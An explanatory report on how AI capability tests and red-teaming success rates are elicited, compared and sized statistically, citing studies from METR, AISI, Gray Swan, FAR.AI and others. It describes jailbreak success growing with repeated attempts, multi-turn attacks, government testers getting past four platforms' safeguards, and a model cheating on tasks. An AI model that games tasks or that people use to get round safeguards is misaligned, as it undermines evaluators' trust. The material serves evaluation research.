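One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was present. The researcher who ran the comparison still thought small changes, such as prompts telling the model not to give up early, could produce moderate gains.

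The finding is less at odds with AISI's results than it seems, because METR's starting budget was already more than three times the 2.5 million tokens at which AISI's horizons looked so low, and most of METR's tasks were fairly short. The finding also covers only two models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop of acting and observing, while GPT-5 did better with a scaffold that proposes several actions and picks the highest rated. So the choice of scaffold mattered, but the more elaborate or expensive one was not always better. Testers have to find the best scaffold for each model by experiment, and AISI published a structured protocol for doing so in July 2025.

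### How much effort would an attacker make?

If testers can't find the limit of a model's capability, they need another way to decide when to stop. The usual standard is to match the effort of a realistic attacker. If the attacker could run code, make hundreds of attempts or remove the model's refusals, the testers should do the same. If the attacker could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers should also train it further on the dangerous task.

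Under this standard, the right budget depends on the threat. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could achieve. A single score shows only one of these, and they recommend reporting the whole curve of scores across budgets.

Small test budgets are hard to defend as realistic, at least for hacking. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an amateur could afford. An attacker also needs only one success against one target, whereas testers must pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

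AISI recommends looking at the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At very small budgets almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is sensible for an attacker who wants to limit spending, and so for a tester imitating one. That budget is too low for an attacker, such as a state, that cares about success and hardly at all about cost.

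An average success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, 25 attempts will produce at least one success 72% of the time. But a 5% success rate could also mean that the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, in which case repeating achieves nothing. Real results lie between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Testers have to report results for each task so that others can work out what a persistent attacker would gain.

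Realistic attackers will also be able to do more over time. As the price per token falls, an attack that only a government can afford at release may be cheap a year later, while the same model is still in use. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them when that happens. Testers should therefore consider what attackers could do over the whole time the model is available, which requires some margin above today's methods.

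#### What developers have committed to

Developers could settle much of this in their frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

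The low scores partly reflect a high standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, the lowest of the four areas in the assessment, so companies have less to copy from one another there.

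Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The assessment also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification.

These gaps undermine the attacker standard. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, testers cannot decide whether to count a well-funded but unlikely attacker. And if a framework doesn't specify the attacker's money, skill and time, nobody can show that the company tested too lightly. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct, so a company may test much harder than its framework requires, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

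### Days with the model, on a shared connection

Independent testers often cannot match a determined attacker, even when they want to. METR reports that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first try out the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix avoidable failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in total. These runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Staff also have to check for cheating and for runs that were short of tokens.

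Testers who get only days with a model have to drop part of this work. Elicitation is an obvious part to cut, because a test still produces a score without it. Unlike a skipped task, a skipped week of trying out prompts doesn't show in the results.

Shared, rate-limited connections also make large token budgets impractical. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per run, could take almost 18 billion tokens. If the connection allowed a million tokens a minute and every run used its full budget, the test would last more than 12 days. The bill would be about $3,600 at AISI's average cost per run, so in this case the rate limit is a bigger obstacle than the money.

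Longer tasks can be expensive to test. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. At roughly the price per token of AISI's most expensive hacking runs, one billion-token attempt would cost $1,200, and 355 would cost over $400,000. Testers can save some money by using optstop, a tool released by AISI that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

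Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. This gives testers a reason not to complain loudly about short deadlines.

Good access to a model helps testers, but it doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, a guide to setting up Codex, and a version of the model without its safeguards (METR, 2026). METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

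Outside testers also rely on developers to tell them whether the testers' elicitation was good enough. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" during the evaluation of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A developer's answers are useful because it knows how it trained the model and which methods bring out the model's abilities, but it also has the strongest interest in a low score. Closer access could reduce this dependence, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

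### Academic studies of outdated models

Much of the published evidence about what AI can't do comes from academic studies, which often fall further short of a model's best performance than any developer's test does. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited studies in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It started with 112,303 records, published mainly between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept 18,574 that evaluated a named language model on an applied task. A language model sorted the records and extracted the details.

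To measure how outdated the tested models were, the audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each study, the audit calculated the gap in score between the best model tested and the best model publicly available when the researchers ran the test. Across 12,668 studies, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

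That headline figure depends heavily on guesswork, because only 18.4% of the studies with available full text gave a test date and the auditors had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 studies that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their test dates may also tend to use newer models, so the true typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures, both of which show studies lagging behind the frontier.

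The finding about missing details is more solid, and more worrying for anyone trying to judge elicitation. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can switch this on or off. Of 524 full-text studies of such models, only 111 reported which setting they used. Yet the auditors estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A reader may therefore conclude that AI fails at a task when the study tested only an old, cheap model with reasoning off and no tools.

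Small shortfalls of this kind can add up. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's ability, and their effects multiply, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real effects are not independent, because a good tool can make up for a poor prompt. They also did not rerun any study with a better model, so the audit cannot show how many conclusions were wrong. Even so, a published failure is weak evidence of safety unless the study names the model, the date and the settings.

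### Is light testing enough for a weak model?

Full elicitation takes substantial resources, so testers may want to save it for models that come close to a danger threshold. They may reason that if a model fails badly in a quick test, no plausible improvement in prompts or tools would make it dangerous.

A low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold when the margin is larger than the elicitation gap. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its hacking horizon reaches 40 hours, and a quick test at 2.5 million tokens gives an estimate of 2 hours. If a bigger budget multiplies the horizon by seven, as it did for AISI's best models, the better estimate is 14 hours, which is still well below the threshold. But if the threshold were 10 hours, a developer relying on the quick test would clear a model that was already past it.

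The developer also has to know the current size of the gap. If the multiplier nearly tripled over a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would rise from seven to about twenty. A new model that scored 2 hours in the same quick test would then have a horizon of about 40 hours, so the whole margin would be gone even though the score looked as reassuring as it did the year before.

A score of zero is especially easy to misread. Every model fails The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, on a small token budget, so failing under those conditions cannot show that a model is far from completing it. Easier tasks and credit for partial progress help testers judge how far away a model is. McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 100 million tokens and counted how many steps each completed. Within that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, while Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving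 near the top. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was a long way from completing the attack, but getting that evidence took heavy testing.

For software work, the margin that once justified lighter testing has shrunk quickly. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. Seven months later, its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Light testing is easier to defend in fields where models still fail at tasks much simpler than the dangerous one.

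Testers can check whether their usual cap on computing is high enough by giving each new model a very large computing budget on only a few tasks and seeing whether its score is still rising at the cap. AISI is trying to develop this check into a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computing no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Testers could also use a positive control, meaning a model known to have the dangerous ability. If that model fails a quick test, then failing the same test can't show that another model lacks the ability.

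## When can red-teaming success rates be compared?

Effort affects tests of safeguards as much as tests of ability. A red team that makes more attempts will usually get past a model's safeguards more often, so a low attack success rate can mean the safeguards are strong or the red team stopped early. People still compare these rates to decide whether a new model is safer than the old one, or which company protects its models best.

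To interpret an attack success rate, a reader needs to know which harmful goals the red team pursued, how many attempts it made at each, and which scoring rule it used. The scoring rule defines what counts as a success and how several attempts combine into one verdict on a goal. Graders sometimes misapply the rule, but two rates can be impossible to compare even when graders make no mistakes.

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, it is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a red team makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 60 of the 5,000 attempts work, covering 40 different goals. The attack success rate is 40%, even though only 1.2% of the attempts succeeded.

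### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Just as the patients in a trial stand in for future patients, the goals in a red-teaming test stand in for all the goals attackers might have. The estimand, or quantity being estimated, is the chance that an attack would succeed on a goal from that wider set, under stated conditions and by a stated definition of success.

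On this account, two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they are meant to estimate (their estimands) are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, would not show which drug is better, however many patients were enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately estimates its estimand. A test can lack this validity if its goals don't resemble the ones the testers care about.

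The first condition may sound too obvious to need stating, but well-known red-teaming studies have broken it, mainly in how they count attempts.

### What 392 attempts do to a 1% chance

If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392.

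Huang and colleagues tested their own attack method against an established one on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were calculated differently. Huang and colleagues had collected 392 responses to each harmful request with their own method and scored the most promising one, but had collected only one response per request with the established method. Their method may still be better, but it can't be judged from these two rates.

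Repeating a plain harmful request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of sending the harmful request unchanged. They gave each method about 50 tries per goal but gave the baseline only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, its success rate reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, and most had scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different graders, but it suggests that much of the methods' apparent advantage came from having more tries.

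Llama 2 is more than three years old, and its success rates don't indicate those of current models, but the arithmetic still applies to any model whose answers vary from run to run.

As with capability tests, a reader can't simply put a published average into the formula, because repeated attempts don't raise the success rate on goals where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt success rate against Llama 2 stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts was much higher under some settings than others. Under those settings, more of the goals had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

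The order of two models can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. For example, model A might comply 2% of the time on every goal, while model B always complies on 5% of goals and never on the others. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is 2% for A and 5% for B, so A looks safer. With 100 attempts per goal, A's rate rises to 87% and B's stays at 5%.

### "Harmful" goals that harm nobody

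The choice of goals can undermine validity even when two studies count attempts the same way. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. When simply asked once, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% of those in a few categories.

Those rates are less alarming given that some of the requests did not clearly break OpenAI's policy. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in this category clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

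Harmless goals also hide real differences between models. Suppose 30% of the goals are harmless and every model rightly helps with them. A model that complies with 1% of the harmful goals then scores about 31%, and one that complies with 10% scores 37%, even though the second model complies with harmful goals ten times as often.

A success rate also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that companies also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index that measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. This combined score may help someone choose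 a model, but it isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

### Single messages, conversations and settings

Some red-teaming tests use a single message per attack, and others use a conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models both ways in *proprietary problems*. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% on single messages to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell by 34.74 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Extra attempts alone should not lower a success rate, so the two formats seem to test partly different weaknesses. A low success rate in one format is therefore poor evidence of a low rate in the other.

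Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, because Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single messages and ran 6,986 conversational attacks in total. Cisco also found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points, so a rate for that model can hardly be interpreted without knowing the reasoning setting.

Success rates also depend on safeguards outside the model. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one biology test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, as versions with the full production safeguards had done throughout. The success rate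 on this test could have been zero or very high, depending on the version and the filters.

The date of testing can also affect whether success rates are comparable. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%.

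### Why system cards are hard to set side by side

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with its predecessor. This comparison can be fair if the developer keeps the goals, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the red team the same. It then shows whether the developer's safeguards have improved, but not how they compare with those of other companies.

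Two models may be equally well protected even if one system card reports a 3% success rate on single attempts and another reports 25%, about eight times as high, for the best of ten. If the first model is about equally vulnerable on every attack goal, a 3% chance per attempt becomes 26% over ten attempts.

A reader could convert one rate into the other if both companies published the results of every attempt at every goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their rates ambiguously, and that correcting for differences afterwards is often impossible without very detailed records. GovAI wants companies to use shared benchmarks and a standard way of reporting how easily people can bypass their safeguards. It also wants separate results for each major way companies offer a model, since its protections may differ between platforms.

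### Gray Swan's rate per attempt

Two independent projects already apply the same rule to models from several companies. Gray Swan, a security company, runs private benchmarks on each new release. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a safeguard. For help with biological weapons, this chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026.

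That benchmark uses the same counting rule for all 54 models, so its figures can be used to rank them if the gaps exceed random error. With 1,000 attempts per model, for example, the gap between Astra and Sol could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Astra and Neon could not.

The figures don't measure how well a model would resist a persistent attacker. Over 100 independent attempts, Astra's rate could be anything from 2.9% to 95%, depending on how evenly vulnerability is spread across the goals, and an attacker who learns from each failure might do even better.

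Gray Swan also runs public competitions, and has changed how it counts breaks in them. The more recent results count 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million user messages, or 2.8%. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which covers older models, counted breaks per chat, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had a rate of 1.45%. These two rates don't show that models got worse, because the competitions had different goals and a chat can contain many messages, so 1.45% per chat may be equivalent to far less than 1.45% per message. A third possible rate is the share of participants who achieved at least one break, which was 26% (1,179 of 4,508) in the more recent results.

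### FAR.AI's price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls an attack reliable only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful goals in a field, such as chemistry or cyberattack. The team had 1,500 candidate attacks, 500 of them designed by one experienced red-teamer. It tried every candidate on 8 goals per field, the promising ones on 24 more, and only those still succeeding on the full set of 72.

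The estimated cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidates an attacker must test to find a reliable one, times the number of attempts per candidate. A careful attacker saves money by dropping weak candidates after a quick check. The table shows the range across four fields (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

| Model | Attacker who checks candidates first | Attacker who tests every candidate fully |
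|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

In the fifth field, biology, the team found no reliable attack on any of the four models, so finding one would cost more than $14,200 for each model.

The ranking is solid within this set of attacks, since the order of the models never changed when FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind the estimate one at a time. The dollar amounts are much less solid. They rise roughly in proportion to the number of attempts an attacker makes to confirm that an attack is reliable, which ranged from 21 to 441 under the assumptions FAR.AI tried. The estimated cost also falls as the required share of goals rises above 75%, partly because a stricter standard takes fewer attempts to confirm,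 even though a real attacker should find a stricter standard harder to meet. The estimate also includes the price a developer charges for using its model, so a price cut would make the model look less secure even if its safeguards stayed the same.

FAR.AI's own figures also differ. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field at $24, while the technical report puts it at $206. The lower figure probably comes from a simpler measure, also described in the report, that divides total spending by the number of reliable attacks found. This gives the average cost per attack when there are hundreds, many of them near-copies. The $206 figure estimates the cost of finding the first one.

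The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound that FAR.AI calculated from finding no reliable attacks. It applies to someone using FAR.AI's tools to search the same kind of candidate attacks. The announcement acknowledges that an expert could probably find far more successful attacks, and that expertise increased the number of reliable attacks about tenfold for some models.

A model can therefore do well on FAR.AI's measure even if attacks on it have a noticeable success rate on Gray Swan's. An attack that worked on half of the goals would not count as reliable, but it might be enough for an attacker with one goal. FAR.AI's figure is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who wants a dependable assistant for a long project, and Gray Swan's to the risk from one who tries once and gives up.

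### Does the same red team measure a stronger model equally well?

Suppose a developer keeps the same goals, number of attempts, scoring rule and red team for years, and the success rate falls with each new model. The safeguards may have improved, or the models may have become too capable for this red team to fool.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful goals, using four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each method got up to 25 tries at a goal, and a pair's success rate was the highest that any method achieved. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

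Stronger models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. Success against a target fell gradually as its score approached that of the strongest attacker, and then dropped quickly once the target was ahead. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a formula to this pattern:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

The gap is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, with both scores converted to log-odds. Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human red-teamers will do by assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula implies that this person would succeed on about 82% of goals against a model that scores 70%, 31% against a model that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against a model that scores 95%.

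The drop from 31% to 11% is real. If the people who might misuse the model are no more capable than the red team, they will also find it harder to break. But attackers can use AI models of their own, which keep improving while the target model stays on the market. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

The forecast is fragile for very strong models, because it depends heavily on small score differences that exams can barely measure near 100%. The formula gives a human red team a success rate of 4.6% against a model that scores 97% and 0.7% against one that scores 99%, a roughly sevenfold difference.

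Other evidence counts against the general claim that more capable models are harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Exam scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

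The two findings can be reconciled. Panfilov and colleagues compared models ranging from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, so their capabilities differed enormously. Leading models differ less in capability, and differences in companies' spending on safeguards can easily outweigh those differences. Panfilov and colleagues also left four early Llama models out of their main fit because they were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. FAR.AI's results also support this explanation, with a gap of more than a hundredfold between leading models released around the same time.

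A low success rate may reflect a weak red team, but testers shouldn't assume that it does. They can check by repeating part of the test with stronger attackers, just as they can check a capability score by raising the token budget. If success rises steeply with the attacker's ability, the original rate mostly reflected the red team's limits. If it stays low, the safeguards explain more of the original result. Human red-teamers also have an advantage over the study's automated attackers because they carry what they learn from one goal to the next.

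### Counting expert hours

For every system it has tested, the UK AI Security Institute has found an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. If it reported only whether it succeeded, every system would have the same score, so it also records how long its experts needed to find each attack.

In one comparison, the institute tested two models released six months apart for help with biological misuse. The attacks it found performed about equally well, but finding the first took 10 minutes of expert time and finding the second took more than 7 hours. Success rates would not have shown this roughly 40-fold increase. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed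 ones.

The hours a search takes are also an imperfect measure. The 40-fold figure seems to compare just two searches, and luck plays a large part in how long a search takes. If a break were equally likely to turn up in any minute, searches of 10 minutes and 7 hours would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600, though real searches are probably less random than that. The stronger evidence that the second model was harder to break is that the experts had to invent a new attack for it, while a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first.

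The experts also learn from each model they break, and they get better tools. If they became twice as fast between the two tests, the second model was about 80 times harder to break than the first, rather than 40. Comparisons over several years therefore need some record of how skilled the experts were at each point.

### When red-teaming need not produce a number

Much red-teaming has purposes other than measurement, such as proving that a problem exists or finding problems that nobody had thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exclude such work from their argument. Fixing the goals and the number of attempts in advance would hinder this kind of red-teaming, because the red team could not follow up a surprising weakness.

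The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, ran tests of this kind in spring 2026. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms. Each test took under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios and did not report which platform produced which results.

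These tests cannot rank the four platforms, and GAO did not try to. They do show that a small team could get past the safeguards of all four within a day, since showing this takes only one success per platform. The results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because GAO needed one feasible plan from each platform, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 54 of 72 goals. The two groups also probably tested different models.

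Red-teamers don't need comparable numbers to discover attacks, but discovery alone doesn't help much with release decisions. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, so showing that one more model can be broken is unlikely to change anyone's mind about it. Developers and regulators need to know how hard the break was to find, and measuring that requires fixed rules. Discovery can still supply attacks for such a test. Gray Swan, for example, collects new attacks through open competitions and then uses them to test models on its benchmarks.

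## How much testing keeps confidence constant as the stakes rise?

If a model responds to 520 harmful requests and none of its answers is harmful, its true harm rate may still be above zero, because a rare harm can easily fail to appear in 520 trials.

To find out how high the true rate could be, let *p* be the chance of harm on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate:

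*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30. For 520 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one harm in 174 trials. For 2,100, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

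These bounds are not estimates of the harm rate. If one model has 520 clean trials and another has 2,100, the first model's bound is about four times as high even if the two are equally safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. It recommends combining the test result with everything else the assessor knows.

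### How far a clean result should shift a belief

One way to do this is to compare two hypotheses about the model, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does. Under the first, the model's harm rate is an unacceptable *p*. Under the second, the rate is acceptable, and Kaur usually sets it at half of *p* because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

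likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the chance of danger was 50% before the test. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, then 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.073 and lower the chance to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the same trials give a ratio of 0.77 and lower it only to about 44%. The test provides very little evidence about the rarer harm because both kinds of model would usually pass.

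Kaur also uses a simpler standard called false certification, the chance that a model with the unacceptable rate produces no harm in the test. The table shows how many clean trials each standard requires.

| Unacceptable harm rate | False certification below 5% | Odds of danger cut tenfold | Odds of danger cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
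| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A false certification rate below 5% is easy to misread as a less than 5% chance that a model that passes is dangerous. A model with a 1% harm rate passes a 299-trial test 5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate passes 22% of the time. Because a pass is unlikely in both cases, it only lowers a 50% chance that the model has the higher rate to about 18%.

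Requiring zero harmful answers would also fail the acceptable model in this example 78% of the time. Testers would need roughly 2,000 trials, and would have to allow about a dozen harmful answers, to pass the acceptable model about 80% of the time while passing the dangerous one at most 5% of the time. Allowing a dozen makes sense for mild harms, but it is hard to imagine a company announcing that it had done so for weapons.

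The required likelihood ratio depends on the losses from mistakes. In Kaur's framework, a developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are below the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from a mistaken release. If a mistaken release is 100 times as bad and the odds start out even, the test has to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean trials at a 1% harm rate. If other evidence has already lowered the chance of danger to 10%, 478 clean trials are enough.

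### Thirty times the stakes

Suppose a developer tolerated a harm rate of up to 1% for last year's model and used 299 clean trials to support its release. This year's model is more capable, so each harmful event would do ten times as much damage. It also has three times as many uses. The expected damage is:

expected damage = harm rate × number of uses × damage per event

To keep the expected damage the same, the tolerable harm rate has to fall thirtyfold, from 1% to one in 3,000. For the same 5% false certification, the number of clean trials then rises to:

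ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/3,000) ≈ 8,986

A model at the new limit would pass the old 299-trial test 91% of the time.

Whether a developer can run 30 times as many trials depends on what each trial involves. The UK AI Security Institute paid an average of $10 per long hacking attempt. At that price, the total cost would rise from about $3,000 to $90,000, which a large company could easily afford. But if each trial required an expert to work with the model for 16 hours, as in Anthropic's recent biology tests, 8,986 trials would take about 72 years of full-time expert work.

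Higher stakes don't always require proportionally more trials. If the line between acceptable and unacceptable rates stays at 1% but a mistaken release becomes ten times as harmful, the developer needs stronger evidence about the same rate. A hundredfold cut in the odds takes 915 trials, about twice the 458 needed for a tenfold cut. The thirtyfold increase comes from having to rule out a much rarer harm. Releasing first to a tenth of the planned users would raise the tolerable rate to one in 300, and 898 clean trials would then be enough.

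### When no benchmark is large enough

If the stakes rose thirtyfold again, the developer would need about 270,000 clean trials. At some point this becomes impossible, and Kaur calculates where. The lowest harm rate that a clean benchmark can address is approximately:

lowest rate ≈ 2 × ln(required cut in the odds) / largest feasible number of trials

With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only if the unacceptable rate is above about one in 72,000. Cutting the odds tenfold requires a rate above about one in 22,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is rarer than this, since nobody has good estimates for the most catastrophic harms. For harms that are rarer, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

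The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and simple chat tests can exceed it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or 3.13 million per model. But these answers were far from independent, because they all came from the same 313 requests.

A more sensitive scoring rule can also reduce the number of trials needed. If graders count borderline answers as harmful, the rate they are trying to rule out is higher, so fewer trials suffice. But this changes the claim from "catastrophic answers are rare" to "borderline answers are rare", and somebody has to argue that the second supports the first.

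Engineers who test safety-critical software have faced the same difficulty for decades. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that gaining confidence from failure-free tests may require an infeasible amount of testing unless the assessor has other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for the lack of failures. It adds that a few failures can sometimes help, which fits the earlier example of tolerating a dozen harmful answers.

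### Why 2,400 answers can count as 407

All the sample sizes so far assume independent trials, but most test sets do not have them. Testers often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each, or ask the same question several times. If the model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new question would.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by the *design effect*:

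design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of trials in a cluster of related trials, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The result of the division is the *effective sample size*, which equals the number of trials when ρ is 0 and the number of clusters when ρ is 1.

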